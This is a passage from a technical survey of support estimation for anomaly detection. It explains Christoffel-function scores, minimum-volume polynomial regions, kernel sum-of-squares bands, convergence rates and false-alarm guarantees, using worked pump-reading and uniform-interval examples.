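These polynomials are orthonormal, meaning that each has an average square of 1 over the training data and the product of any two different ones averages zero. Since there are C(p+d, d) of them, the average of Q over the training points is exactly C(p+d, d). The six pump readings have Q values of 4.31, 1.95, 2.74, 2.74, 1.95 and 4.31, which average 3, or C(3, 2).

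The average score is a natural first threshold, since the analyst knows it before seeing any scores. Lasserre and Pauwels used this threshold, which was 15 for d = 4, to draw a boundary around points from two Gaussians in the plane, and it enclosed most of the points. But the average can be too strict. For the pump, a threshold of 3 flags the training readings at 0 and 8, a third of the data. Raising the threshold to c times the average flags at most a fraction 1/c of the training points. Setting the threshold from held-out data, as for other detectors, controls the false alarms more precisely.

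Stretching, rotating or shifting the data doesn't change the score. Such an affine map sends x to Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix. Each monomial in the new coordinates is a combination of monomials of the same or lower degree in the old ones. So v(Ax + b) = T v(x) for some fixed invertible matrix T, and the moment matrix becomes TMTᵀ. The two changes cancel:

$$v^{T}T^{T}\,(TMT^{T})^{-1}\,T v=v^{T}M^{-1}v$$

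Converting one column from metres to millimetres can change how a KDE or a kNN distance ranks inputs, but not how this score ranks them. Taking logarithms is not an affine map and does change the score.

At degree 1, v(x) consists of 1 and the coordinates, and M contains only the means and the average products of pairs of coordinates. Inverting it in blocks gives

$$Q(x)=1+(x-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

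which is 1 plus the squared Mahalanobis distance. The Christoffel score thus extends the old baseline, with d controlling how complicated the boundary can be.

### The smallest polynomial that equals 1 at the input

A second definition of the Christoffel function explains why the score rises away from the data. Among all polynomials P of degree at most d that equal 1 at x, find the one with the smallest average square over the training points:

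$$\frac{1}{Q(x)}=\min_{P(x)=1}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i)^{2}$$

Billet, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026), in *Early Failure Prediction from Near-Anomaly Detection*, explain why the score is higher outside the support than inside it. If x is outside, P can be nearly zero on all the data and still equal 1 at x, so the minimum is small and the score is large. If x is inside, a polynomial that equals 1 at x must also be sizeable at the data around it, so the minimum is larger and the score is smaller.

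The two definitions agree because the minimization problem has an explicit solution. If P(z) = cᵀv(z), the average square is cᵀMc and the condition is cᵀv(x) = 1. At the minimum, Mc must be a multiple of v(x), so c is a multiple of M⁻¹v(x). The condition then gives c = M⁻¹v(x)/Q(x), and the minimum value of cᵀMc is 1/Q(x).

The minimum problem still makes sense when M has no inverse. M has no inverse when some nonzero polynomial of degree at most d is zero at every training point. This is unavoidable when n is less than C(p+d, d), and it also happens when the data satisfies an exact polynomial equation of degree at most d. For example, the feature vectors that Sun and colleagues scale to length one all lie on the unit sphere, so the polynomial ‖z‖² − 1 is zero at each of them. If an input x is off the sphere, dividing that polynomial by ‖x‖² − 1 gives one that equals 1 at x and zero on all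 the data. The minimum is then zero and the score is infinite, even if x misses the sphere only by a rounding error.

Pauwels, Putinar and Lasserre (2018), in *Data analysis from empirical moments and the Christoffel function*, handle this case with a pseudo-inverse of M, which ignores the directions in which M is zero and gives finite scores for inputs on the sphere. The rank of M also indicates the dimension of the set on which the data lies. In the plane with d = 4, M has 15 rows, but its rank is only 9 for data on a circle. They prove that if the data has a density on such a curve or surface, the sample matrix has the correct rank with probability one once n reaches that rank.

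### The uniform distribution on an interval

Suppose the data is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, with so many points that averages over the data equal averages over the interval. The orthonormal polynomials are then multiples of the Legendre polynomials, the first few of which are

$$P_0=1,\quad P_1=x,\quad P_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(3x^{2}-1),\quad P_3=\tfrac{1}{2}(5x^{3}-3x),\quad P_4=\tfrac{1}{8}(35x^{4}-30x^{2}+3)$$

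The average of P_k² over the interval is 1/(2k+1). Multiplying each square by 2k+1 makes its average 1, so the score is

$$Q_d(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}(2k+1)\,P_k(x)^{2}$$

For example, when d = 2 and x = 0, the score is 1 + 0 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25. The table shows the score at the centre of the interval, at its end, and at a point outside it.

| Degree d | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 1.5 | Average over the interval |
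|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 9 | 49.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 16 | 317 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.52 | 25 | 2,103 | 5 |

At x = 0, the odd polynomials are zero and each even one after the first adds about 1.27 to the score, so the score grows in proportion to d. At x = 1, every Legendre polynomial equals 1, and the score is (d + 1)². At x = 1.5, the score grows more than sixfold with each added degree, and the factor approaches 6.85.

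The minimising polynomials show where the difference comes from. For x = 0 and d = 2, the best polynomial is 1 − 5z²/3. It falls away on both sides of the centre, but its average square is still 0.44. For x = 1.5, even the best straight line, (1 + 4.5z)/7.75, has a smaller average square of 0.13. It crosses zero inside the interval. Polynomials of higher degree can stay much closer to zero across the whole interval before rising to 1 at 1.5.

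*Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) recalls another classical interpretation of the Christoffel function for data on a line. Its value at x is the largest probability that any distribution with the same first 2d moments as the data can place on x. A distribution that matches the first eight moments of the uniform one could put 28% of its probability at 0, but no more than 0.05% at 1.5. A high score at a point therefore means that any distribution with these moments must place almost no probability there.

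### Polynomial growth inside, exponential growth outside

The same contrast holds in any number of dimensions. Lasserre and Pauwels (2017), in *The empirical Christoffel function with applications in Machine Learning*, assume that the support is bounded and that the density is at least some positive value throughout its interior. At an interior point, the score is then at most a constant times C(p+d, d), which grows like the p-th power of d. The constant is larger closer to the boundary. At any point outside the support, the score grows at least exponentially with d.

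To prove exponential growth at an outside point x, it is enough to find one polynomial that equals 1 at x and is small on the support. Grivet, Henrion and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Anomaly Detection via a Univariate Christoffel Function*, use

$$P(z)=\left(1-\frac{\lVert z-x\rVert^{2}}{b}\right)^{m}$$

where b is the largest squared distance from x to the support. This polynomial has degree 2m. It equals 1 at x, and on the support it lies between 0 and (1 − a/b)ᵐ, where a is the smallest squared distance. Since x is outside, a is positive, and the bound shrinks exponentially as m grows. Lasserre and Pauwels use a sharper "needle" polynomial, which has a tall, narrow peak at x.

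These bounds show the type of growth but are too loose to set a threshold. For the uniform distribution at x = 1.5, the needle argument gives a lower bound of 2^(0.2d − 3) on the score at degree d. That bound exceeds 1 only above degree 15, but the true score at degree 4 is 2,103. The upper bound inside the support is tighter. At x = 0 it is (2d + 7)/π, which is 4.8 at degree 4, compared with a true score of 3.5.

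The score's growth with degree can also serve as a score. Billet and colleagues measure it by dividing the score at a higher degree by the score at a lower one. For the uniform distribution, the ratio of degree 4 to degree 2 is 1.6 at x = 0, 2.8 at x = 1 and 43 at x = 1.5. The researchers use intermediate ratios to find inputs inside the support but close to its edge.

Lasserre and Pauwels also prove that, with exact moments, the estimated region and its boundary converge to the true support and its boundary if the degree rises and the threshold on the scaled Christoffel function falls in a suitable sequence. Choosing that sequence requires upper bounds on the support's diameter and volume. At a fixed degree, the Christoffel function computed from n points converges to the exact one everywhere as n grows, but it is harder to determine how quickly the degree d can rise with n.

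All of this concerns high degrees, but Grivet and colleagues note that users rarely choose degrees above 8 or 10. At low degree, the score rises much more steeply beyond the outer edge of the data than in a gap between clumps. With d = 2, the pump reading of 9.5 scored more than four times as high as the impossible reading of 4, whereas the nearest-neighbour distance ranks the two correctly.

### Density and the equilibrium measure

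Inside the support, the score is related to density, but not in the way a KDE is. Under regularity conditions on the support and the density f,

$$\frac{\binom{p+d}{d}}{Q(x)}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{f(x)}{\omega_E(x)}\qquad\text{as }d\to\infty$$

The function ω_E is the density of the equilibrium measure, a distribution that depends only on the shape of the support. On an interval, it is the arrangement that electric charges settle into if they repel each other with a force inversely proportional to distance. They crowd towards the ends. For the interval from −1 to 1,

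$$\omega_E(x)=\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{1-x^{2}}}$$

This explains why the uniform distribution has uneven scores. Its density is 0.5 everywhere on the interval, but ω_E is 0.32 in the middle and rises without limit toward the ends. The detector scores points near the ends as more unusual because the data there are sparse compared with the equilibrium measure. At high degree, a threshold at the average score would flag every point beyond about ±0.77, which is 23% of the genuine data.

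The opposite happens when the data follows the equilibrium measure itself. Its density is lowest in the middle, but f/ω_E is 1 throughout the interior, so the scores there are nearly equal at high degree. A density detector would instead rank the middle as the most anomalous part.

Multiplying by ω_E would recover the density, but ω_E has a known explicit formula only for special shapes, such as balls, boxes and simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts). The analyst also usually doesn't know the support, since the detector is meant to find it. If the support is known, Lasserre and Pauwels suggest dividing the Christoffel function of the data by that of a uniform distribution on the same support. The equilibrium measure then cancels, leaving the density up to a constant factor.

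Lasserre (2023), in *A modified Christoffel function and its asymptotic properties*, removes the factor without knowing the support. The polynomial in the minimum problem now has to average 1 over a small box centred on x, with sides of length ε, rather than equal 1 at x. As d grows, the best polynomial concentrates on the box, and the minimum approaches roughly the probability that the distribution puts there. Dividing by the box's volume, ε^p, gives a density estimate. Growth remains polynomial inside the support and exponential outside, and the only extra work is integrating each monomial over the box. But the analyst also has to choose ε, which acts much like the bandwidth of a KDE. Grivet and colleagues instead avoid the unknown factor by applying a one-variable Christoffel function to squared distances from the input.

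### Searching for the smallest region

An analyst can also find the smallest polynomial region that contains the data, instead of computing a score from averages. Let B be a box known to contain everything of interest. The analyst looks for a polynomial q of degree d for which the region of B where q(x) ≥ 1 contains every training point and has the smallest possible volume. At degree 2, this region is the smallest ellipsoid around the data, provided the points don't all lie in a lower-dimensional plane. At higher degrees, the region can have dents, holes and separate pieces.

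In general, no formula gives the volume of such a region from the coefficients of q, so the exact problem is very hard to solve. Dabbene, Henrion and Lagoa (2015), in *Simple Approximations of Semialgebraic Sets and their Applications to Control*, minimise an upper bound instead. Require q to be non-negative throughout B. Since q is at least 1 on the region and at least 0 elsewhere,

$$\int_B q(x)\,dx\;\ge\;\text{volume of }\{x\in B:q(x)\ge 1\}$$

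The left side is the L1 norm of q, which is linear in the coefficients. We can write q(x) as w(x)ᵀG w(x), where w(x) contains polynomials of up to half the degree and G is a symmetric matrix. If the entries of w are orthonormal on B, the integral of q equals the trace of G (the sum of its diagonal entries), so the left side is also a trace. For ellipsoids, minimising the trace was already a common substitute for minimising the volume.

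The constraints determine which kind of solver is necessary. If the target is a continuous region described by polynomial inequalities g_j(x) ≥ 0, then q must be at least 1 at infinitely many points. Dabbene and colleagues guarantee this by requiring

$$q(x)-1=s_0(x)+\sum_j s_j(x)\,g_j(x)$$

where every s_j is an SOS polynomial. Wherever all the g_j are non-negative, the right side is too, so q is at least 1. A polynomial is SOS exactly when it has the form wᵀGw for some positive semidefinite matrix G, meaning one for which cᵀGc is never negative. Finding the coefficients is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over such matrices. As the degree rises, the minimum of the L1 problem converges to the true volume of the target region, and the fitted region always contains the target.

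The region contains all n training points if q(x_i) ≥ 1 for each i, which gives n linear inequalities in the coefficients. Requiring q to be non-negative on all of B still takes a semidefinite program. If the analyst checks non-negativity only on a fine grid of points, the whole problem is linear and an ordinary linear program can handle a large n, though a fine grid is practical only in a few dimensions. Between grid points q may be negative, in which case its integral no longer bounds the volume, but the region still contains every training point.

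The pump readings show what the linear program does. Take B to be the readings from −4 to 12, so that u runs from −8 to 8. At degree 2, the solution is q = (64 − u²)/48, which is at least 1 for readings from 0 to 8. The gap is inside the region. At degree 4, the solution is

$$q(u)=1-\frac{(u^{2}-4)(u^{2}-16)}{2880}$$

which is at least 1 exactly for readings from 0 to 2 and from 6 to 8. This is the polynomial from the start of the section, turned upside down and rescaled. The region's length has halved from 8 to 4, but the integral has only fallen from 14.2 to 13.5, so the surrogate is a loose bound on the quantity it replaces.

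The region also depends on the choice of box. If the box runs only from −2 to 10, the degree-2 solution is the constant q = 1 and the region is the entire box. Dabbene and colleagues saw milder distortions near the edge of the box in their examples, and recommend a larger box to remove them.

A high degree causes overfitting. A finite set of points has zero volume, so a sufficiently flexible polynomial can shrink its region towards the points. Dabbene and Henrion (2012), in *Minimum volume semialgebraic sets for robust estimation*, fitted polynomials to three points on a line, at −1/2, 0 and 1/4. The region was one interval at degree 2, two at degree 7, and three at degrees 17 and 26, with the intervals shrinking as the degree rose. Raising the degree tightens the fit, as reducing the ball radius does in the union of balls.

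If the degree is moderate and the sample is large, the region also contains most of the unseen data. *Randomized Approximations of the Image Set of Nonlinear Mappings* (Dabbene, Henrion and colleagues, 2015) gives a sufficient sample size that grows in proportion to the number of coefficients. For a degree-4 polynomial in the plane, which has 15 coefficients, 621 random points are enough to be 99% sure that the region misses at most 5% of the probability. This guarantee limits false alarms but not how much empty space the region includes.

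### One stray training point

Every training point imposes a strict constraint on the minimum-volume region, so the region must include even a faulty reading. Suppose the training data for the pump also contains one reading of 4. At degree 4, the best polynomial becomes

$$q(u)=1-\frac{u^{2}(u^{2}-16)}{3072}$$

which is at least 1 for all readings from 0 to 8. A single bad reading has filled the entire gap. Another thousand genuine readings from 0 to 2 and from 6 to 8 wouldn't help, because the polynomial already satisfies their constraints. With a higher degree, the region could enclose the stray reading in a small interval of its own, but it would also follow the rest of the sample more closely.

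The Christoffel score is less sensitive because each point contributes only one term to an average over n. If an input has score Q and the analyst then adds it to the n training points, its new score is

$$Q_{\text{new}}=\frac{(n+1)\,Q}{n+Q}$$

Adding the reading of 4 to the six pump readings lowers its score from 4.9 to 3.1, below the scores at 0 and 8. The drop is large because there are only six other readings. With 1,000 readings and the same initial score, adding it would leave its score above 4.8.

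Adding a stray point to the training data removes a larger share of its score when it is far from the rest of the data, but the point may remain easy to detect. In one example, d = 4 and 1,000 training points closely follow the uniform distribution on the interval from −1 to 1. Adding one training point at 1.5 lowers the score there from 2,103 to about 678, still far above the value of 25 at the edge of the interval. About 42 copies of the stray point, or 4% of the data, would bring the score at 1.5 below 25.

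More generally, an input that makes up a share s of the training data can't score above 1/s. In the minimum problem, the polynomial must equal 1 at that input, so its average square is at least s. An error that accounts for 10% of the training data therefore scores at most 10, however far it lies from everything else. If the degree is high enough that the average score is well above 10, such an error looks more familiar than typical data.

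### Replacing monomials with kernels

Kernel sum-of-squares models keep the idea of a sum of squares but replace the monomials with the features of a kernel. A kernel such as the Gaussian bump K(x, x′) is the inner product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) of two feature vectors, which may be infinitely long. The model is

$$f(x)=\varphi(x)^{T}A\,\varphi(x)$$

where A is positive semidefinite, so f is never negative. Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2025), in *Scalable and adaptive prediction bands with kernel sum-of-squares*, trace this framework to work by Marteau-Ferey and colleagues from 2020. A central result of that work makes it practical. For a broad class of fitting problems, the best f has the form

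$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}B_{ij}\,K(x,x_i)\,K(x,x_j)$$

where B is an n-by-n positive semidefinite matrix. The analyst never has to write down the feature vectors.

The kernel determines which earlier model this one resembles. With the kernel (1 + xᵀx′)^d, the features are multiples of the monomials up to degree d, and f is an SOS polynomial of degree at most 2d, like the Christoffel score. With a Gaussian kernel and a matrix B that is zero off the diagonal, f is a weighted sum of squared bumps. The square of a Gaussian bump is a narrower Gaussian bump, so this is a weighted KDE up to a constant factor. Nonzero off-diagonal entries add products of different bumps, which an ordinary KDE lacks. The product of two bumps is a smaller bump halfway between them, and its coefficient can be negative. The model can therefore lower f in the gap between two training points without making it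 negative anywhere.

Allain and colleagues use these models to draw prediction bands. Their task is to predict a number Y from an input X, together with a range that should contain Y. They fit a prediction m(X) and a kernel sum-of-squares function f(X), and require

$$f(X_i)\ge\bigl(Y_i-m(X_i)\bigr)^{2}$$

at every fitting point, while keeping the average of f small and f itself smooth. The band from m − √f to m + √f then contains all the fitting data. This closely resembles the minimum-volume problem, with the average of f in place of the volume. It isn't a support estimate for X, however, because the band limits only Y and accepts any X.

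A very wide Gaussian kernel gives a band of constant width, while a very narrow one gives a band that wiggles from point to point. Like the minimum-volume region, the band is sensitive to stray points, because each one forces f upwards. Requiring the band to contain only a chosen share of the fitting points would reduce this sensitivity but make the optimisation problem non-convex. Allain and colleagues instead require it to contain every fitting point, then rescale the finished band on held-out data.

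## How fast each method recovers the support

Unions of balls, KDE level sets and Christoffel level sets can all approach the true support as n grows, if the analyst adjusts the radius, bandwidth or degree at the right rate. Statisticians have proved how quickly the error shrinks for every distribution that meets certain conditions. Experiments can't establish this for every such distribution. But the conditions are hard to check, and the error shrinks very slowly in high dimensions.

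### Measuring the error

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the greatest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other. The pump's support runs from 0 to 2 and from 6 to 10. Balls of radius 1 around the six training readings give an estimate that runs from −1 to 3 and from 5 to 9. The Hausdorff distance between this estimate and the support is 1, because the estimate extends 1 too far at three of its ends and stops 1 short of 10. The convex hull of the readings runs from 0 to 8, and its Hausdorff distance from the support is 2.

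The other common measure is the volume of the symmetric difference, the set of points that belong to exactly one of the two sets. This volume is 4 for the union of balls and 6 for the convex hull.

An estimate can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A stray interval of length 0.01 near a reading of 100 would add only 0.01 to the volume but raise the Hausdorff distance to about 90. A tiny hole in the estimate at a reading of 8 would hardly change either measure, but it would create a piece of boundary 2 units from the true one. Vu and colleagues therefore also bound the Hausdorff distance between the boundaries.

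For a detector, a bound on the Hausdorff distance is more useful than a bound on the volume. If the distance is at most 0.1, the detector flags every input more than 0.1 away from the support. A bound on the volume doesn't guarantee that the detector flags any particular input.

### Conditions on the boundary and the density

Most of the rates below assume that a ball of some fixed radius R can roll along both sides of the boundary. At every boundary point, one such ball must be able to touch the point while staying inside the support, and another while staying outside it. A disc meets this condition, but a square doesn't, because no ball can reach into its corners. The condition also excludes necks and gaps narrower than 2R. For the pump, R can be at most 1, half the length of the lower clump.

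Excluding corners is a real restriction. If several independent measurements each have a fixed range, together they fill a box.

The number r describes how quickly the density falls towards the edge of the support. At a distance t inside the edge, the density must be at least a constant times t^r. The pump has r = 0, since its density never falls below 0.1 on the support. If the density falls to zero linearly, r is 1. A density that falls to zero makes the edge harder to find because few points land near it. With a uniform density on the interval from 0 to 1, a tenth of the readings lie within 0.1 of the left end, compared with a hundredth for the density 2x.

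### Balls, R-convex hulls and polynomials

For r = 0 and a rolling ball, Vu and colleagues cite a result by Cuevas and Rodríguez-Casal (2004) that the Hausdorff error of the union of balls is of order (log n / n)^(1/p). A counting argument explains this rate. A unit cube in p dimensions contains 10^p cells of side 0.1, and balls of radius about 0.1 can cover the support only if nearly every cell has a training point in or near it. The logarithm appears because random points leave some cells empty until n is several times the number of cells.

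The R-convex hull is what remains of the space after the analyst removes every open ball of radius R that contains no training point. Rodríguez Casal (2007) proved an error of order n^(−2/(p+1)) for it, in both Hausdorff distance and volume. This rate is faster because the method uses the smoothness of the boundary. An empty ball of radius R that cuts to a depth t into the support must remove a wide, shallow cap. The cap's width is proportional to √t in each of the p − 1 directions along the boundary, so its volume is proportional to t^((p+1)/2). Among n random points, an empty cap typically has a volume of about 1/n, which gives the rate. The analyst must supply R, though, and Vu and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for more than two dimensions.

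Vu and colleagues prove that the Christoffel level set converges to the support at a rate arbitrarily close to n^(−1/(p+2r+2)). The rate holds for the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, the Hausdorff distance between their boundaries, and the volume of their symmetric difference.

A minimax lower bound gives the best rate that any estimator can achieve on the hardest distribution in a class. Mammen and Tsybakov (1995) found that this rate is n^(−1/p) for a class of piecewise smooth boundaries when error is measured by volume. The R-convex hull can converge faster only because the rolling-ball condition requires smoother boundaries.

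When the density falls gradually to zero at the boundary, the union of balls has a volume error close to n^(−1/(p+r)), which Biau and colleagues (2008) proved for r = 1 and r = 2. Patschkowski and Rohde (2016), in *Adaptation to lowest density regions with application to support recovery*, proved a lower bound of the same order for methods that are not given r, for r up to 2. In these cases, other methods can improve little on the union of balls unless the boundary has more structure to exploit.

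### Thresholding a density estimate

A plug-in estimator estimates the density and keeps the region where the estimate exceeds a chosen level τ. Cuevas and Fraiman (1997) analysed this approach for the support, where τ has to fall towards zero. Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, study fixed levels above zero.

Their rate depends on two numbers. The first, β, measures how smooth the density is. A value of 1 means its slope is bounded, and higher values mean it is smoother. The second, γ, measures how sharply the density crosses the level τ. For small ε, the region where the density is within ε of τ, but not equal to it, must have a volume of at most a constant times ε^γ. If the density crosses τ at a steady slope, γ is 1.

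At a single point, a KDE with the usual bandwidth has an error of order n^(−β/(2β+p)). It puts a point on the wrong side of the level only if the true density there differs from τ by no more than that error. The volume of misplaced points is therefore about the error raised to the power γ, or n^(−γβ/(2β+p)) up to a logarithmic factor. Rigollet and Vert also prove lower bounds showing that this approach is close to the best possible.

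If the density is flat exactly at the threshold τ, a tiny error in the estimate could add or remove the whole flat region. This could happen to the pump's upper clump at τ = 0.1, because the density is 0.1 throughout it. Rigollet and Vert raise the threshold slightly to exclude such regions, or lower it slightly to include them, and the adjustment shrinks as n grows.

The support can be recovered at a faster rate than a level set above zero. Patschkowski and Rohde show that the best rate for the support is n^(−γβ/(β+p)), apart from a logarithmic factor. With β = γ = 1 in the plane, this is n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/4) for the level set. The rate is faster even though data is scarcest at the edge of the support, because the variance of a KDE at a point is roughly proportional to the density there. The variance is therefore small near the edge, which allows a narrower bandwidth that reduces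 the bias.

A KDE with the usual bandwidth doesn't achieve the best rate for the support, because the bandwidth calculation assumes the largest possible variance everywhere, which leads to too much smoothing at the edge. Patschkowski and Rohde instead choose the bandwidth at each point from an estimate of the local variance. By contrast, Kim and Scott's variable KDE used wider kernels in sparse areas, but it was designed to rank anomalies, not to locate an edge.

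### How many points an error of 0.1 requires

The sample sizes in the table come from setting every constant in the rates to 1 and solving for an error of 0.1. The calculation ignores logarithmic factors, except for the union of balls at r = 0, and treats rates that can only be approached as exact.

| Estimator | r | Error measure | Rate | n for p = 2 | n for p = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union of balls | 0 | Hausdorff | (log n / n)^(1/p) | 650 | 5 × 10²¹ |
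| R-convex hull | 0 | Hausdorff, volume | n^(−2/(p+1)) | 32 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Christoffel | 0 | Hausdorff, volume | n^(−1/(p+2)) | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Union of balls | 1 | Volume | n^(−1/(p+1)) | 1,000 | 10²¹ |
| KDE with local bandwidth | 1 | Volume | n^(−1/(p+1)) | 1,000 | 10²¹ |
| Christoffel | 1 | Hausdorff, volume | n^(−1/(p+4)) | 1,000,000 | 10²⁴ |

All of these sample sizes are feasible in the plane, but in 20 dimensions even the R-convex hull needs about 30 billion points, and every other method needs at least 10²¹. The Christoffel estimator has the slowest proved rate at both values of r, so no theorem supports choosing polynomials over balls for accuracy.

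### Why the Christoffel level set converges

Lasserre and Pauwels proved convergence but did not establish how fast the degree d may rise with n. Vu and colleagues answer this question by combining bounds on the exact Christoffel function with a bound on the sampling error.

Write Λ for the Christoffel function, which is 1/Q, and D for the diameter of the support. At a distance t outside the support, a needle polynomial shows that

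$$\Lambda(x)\;\le\;2^{\,3-\frac{t\,d}{t+D}}$$

At a depth t inside it, a ball of radius t/2 around x fits within the support. The density on that ball is at least a constant times t^r, and the ball's volume is proportional to t^p. The Christoffel function at the centre of a uniformly filled ball shrinks only like d^(−p), so

$$\Lambda(x)\;\ge\;\text{constant}\times\frac{t^{\,p+r}}{d^{\,p}}$$

Suppose t is slightly larger than 1/d, say d^(−(1−ε)) for a small ε. Then td is d^ε, which grows with d, so the outer bound eventually falls faster than any power of d, while the inner bound falls only like a fixed power of d. A threshold between the two bounds therefore separates points at least t inside the support from points more than about t outside it. With exact moments, the error is close to 1/d.

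The remaining step is to replace the exact moments with averages over n points. If the monomials are replaced by polynomials that are orthonormal for the true distribution, the exact moment matrix is the identity I. The relative error in Λ at every x is then at most ‖M − I‖, the largest factor by which the matrix M − I can stretch a vector. With high probability this is no more than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\,\log\binom{p+d}{d}}{n}}$$

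where m is the largest value of the exact score Q on the support. Vu and colleagues prove that m grows no faster than d^(p+2r+1). For the uniform distribution on an interval, this gives d², which agrees with the score of (d + 1)² at the endpoints. To keep the relative error small, n must outgrow d^(p+2r+1). Letting d grow like n^(1/(p+2r+2)) leaves enough room for the logarithm, and an error close to 1/d then gives the stated rate.

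### Unknown constants and measured rates

The formulas for the degree and threshold contain R, r and the constant in the density condition, which an analyst who doesn't know the support won't know either. The estimator still converges if the analyst guesses too low for R and the density constant and too high for r, but it converges more slowly. It remains an open question whether a Christoffel estimator can reach the same rate without these values.

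The constants are also very large. For a uniform distribution on a disc of radius 1, which has R = 1 and r = 0, Vu and colleagues' formulas require at least two trillion points to guarantee an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence. The corresponding figure in the table is 10,000.

In experiments, the estimator's volume error fell faster than n^(−0.25), the slowest rate the theory predicts. Vu and colleagues drew points uniformly from three regions in the plane. They chose the degree that maximises the average of C(p+d, d)/Q over the training points, a rule with no supporting theory, and set the threshold at the highest training score. The measured exponents were −0.31, −0.55 and −0.56. For a union of balls with a radius chosen from the data, the exponents were −0.45 and −0.53 on two of the regions, near the predicted −0.5. On the third, which had a tiny hole, the error rose with n.

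Vu and colleagues conclude that the extra 2 in their exponent may come from the proof, which controls the worst score anywhere on the support. The experiment is too small to settle this, since each exponent comes from medians of ten runs at only two sample sizes. The regions were also level sets of a polynomial, which favours a polynomial estimator. The experiment does illustrate the weakness of volume as a measure, because the union of balls had many spurious holes even with the radius that minimised the volume error. Choosing that radius requires knowing the true region.

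### Data on a lower-dimensional surface

All the figures for p = 20 assume that the data fills all 20 dimensions. If the data lies on a lower-dimensional surface, only the cells that the surface passes through matter in the counting argument for balls, so the number of points required depends on the dimension of the surface rather than on p.

No comparable result exists for the ordinary Christoffel function. Karapetyan, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Recovering Lower-Dimensional Semialgebraic Support of a Measure from its Moments* that all the convergence results they know of require a support that fills the space. For exact moments, they propose a method that first uses the directions in which the moment matrix is zero to get equations for the surface, then selects part of the surface with a threshold on the Christoffel score. Both steps are necessary; for example, the equations alone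 cannot distinguish a semicircle from a full circle.

For the curved side of a cylinder, the two-step method had a Hausdorff error of 0.058 at degree 2. Thresholding the score on a grid of a million points in the surrounding box gave an error of 0.98 at degree 8. However, Karapetyan and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and their grid version was a weak baseline because it used a pseudo-inverse that does not account for departures from the surface.

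*Mollified Christoffel-Darboux Kernels and Density Recovery on Varieties* (Bentancur, Henrion and Velasco, 2026) proves that, on such surfaces, a smoothed version of the score stays bounded inside the support and grows exponentially outside it. The paper also gives explicit rates for recovering a smooth density, but only for data that fills the space. Computing the smoothed score on a surface requires a reference distribution and integrals over that surface, which the moments alone don't provide.

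### Guarantees that need no geometry

Limiting false alarms is much easier than locating the support. Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, estimate the set of states a physical system can reach after a given time. They fit a Christoffel score to part of the data and set the threshold at the highest score among N held-out points.

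Consider the threshold that exactly a share q of familiar inputs would exceed. The probability that all N held-out points fall below it is (1 − q)^N. Setting this probability equal to δ gives

$$q = 1-\delta^{1/N}$$

With confidence 1 − δ, the detector's false-alarm rate is at most q. For N = 2,000 and 99% confidence, q is 0.23%. The bound holds for any continuous score, and q doesn't depend on the dimension, the degree or the shape of the support. Tebjou and colleagues ran a version with 200 held-out points 1,000 times, and the false-alarm rate exceeded 2% in only six runs.

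Similarly, if a less strict threshold flags 50 of 1,000 held-out inputs, the false-alarm rate on new data is below about 6.7% with 99% confidence.

Outliers among the points used for fitting don't invalidate the guarantee, but they can make the region looser. Outliers among the held-out points are more harmful, because one of them can set the threshold. Tebjou and colleagues therefore discard the highest scores, one for each possible outlier. With 1,000 held-out points, of which up to 5% may be outliers, they can be 84% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 6%, and more than 99.9% confident that it is at most 10%.

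Guarantees of this form are called probably approximately correct (PAC): with high probability, the region misses only a small share of the familiar distribution. Devonport, Yang and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Reachability and Support Estimation with Christoffel Functions*, prove one without holding any data back. They set the threshold at the highest training score and show that the false-alarm rate is at most q with confidence 1 − δ if

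$$n\;\ge\;\frac{5}{q}\left(\ln\frac{4}{\delta}+\binom{p+2d}{p}\ln\frac{40}{q}\right)$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree 2d. It is an upper bound on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the level sets of such polynomials can divide in every possible way. A class of sets with a low VC dimension cannot fit a large sample closely by chance.

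For p = 2, d = 10, q = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the VC formula requires 70,307 points. A second proof by Devonport and colleagues, based on a Bayesian version of the theory, reduced this to 11,000 in one example. That proof also covers kernel versions of the Christoffel function, whose VC dimension can be infinite. Calibration gives the same guarantee with 197 held-out points, plus the points used for fitting. With p = 20 and d = 2, the VC formula requires about 3.2 million points, far fewer than the 10²² needed to locate the support.

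Tebjou and colleagues doubt the VC result and present it as a conjecture, because the same points determine both the polynomial and the threshold. This objection seems mistaken, since a VC bound holds for all sets in the class at once, including one that the analyst picks after seeing the data.

All of these guarantees limit only false alarms, so a detector that accepts every input satisfies them. Devonport and colleagues therefore aim for a region of small volume, but their theorems don't bound the volume.

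In one of Tebjou and colleagues' examples, detectors with the same false-alarm guarantee differed widely in how many outside points they wrongly accepted. The familiar data fills four separate squares in the plane. The researchers calibrated every detector on the same 2,000 held-out points, which guaranteed a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% or less with 99% confidence. They then tested points spread evenly over a surrounding box. Of the points outside the squares, the Christoffel detector accepted 49.5% at degree 6 and 7.2% at degree 18. A one-class SVM accepted 65.7%. An isolation forest, which scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the rest, accepted 92.9%. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, accepted 3.4%. A bound on the Hausdorff distance would have limited these errors, but Vu and colleagues' theorem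 doesn't apply because the squares have corners.

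## Whether low density or lying outside the support means unfamiliar

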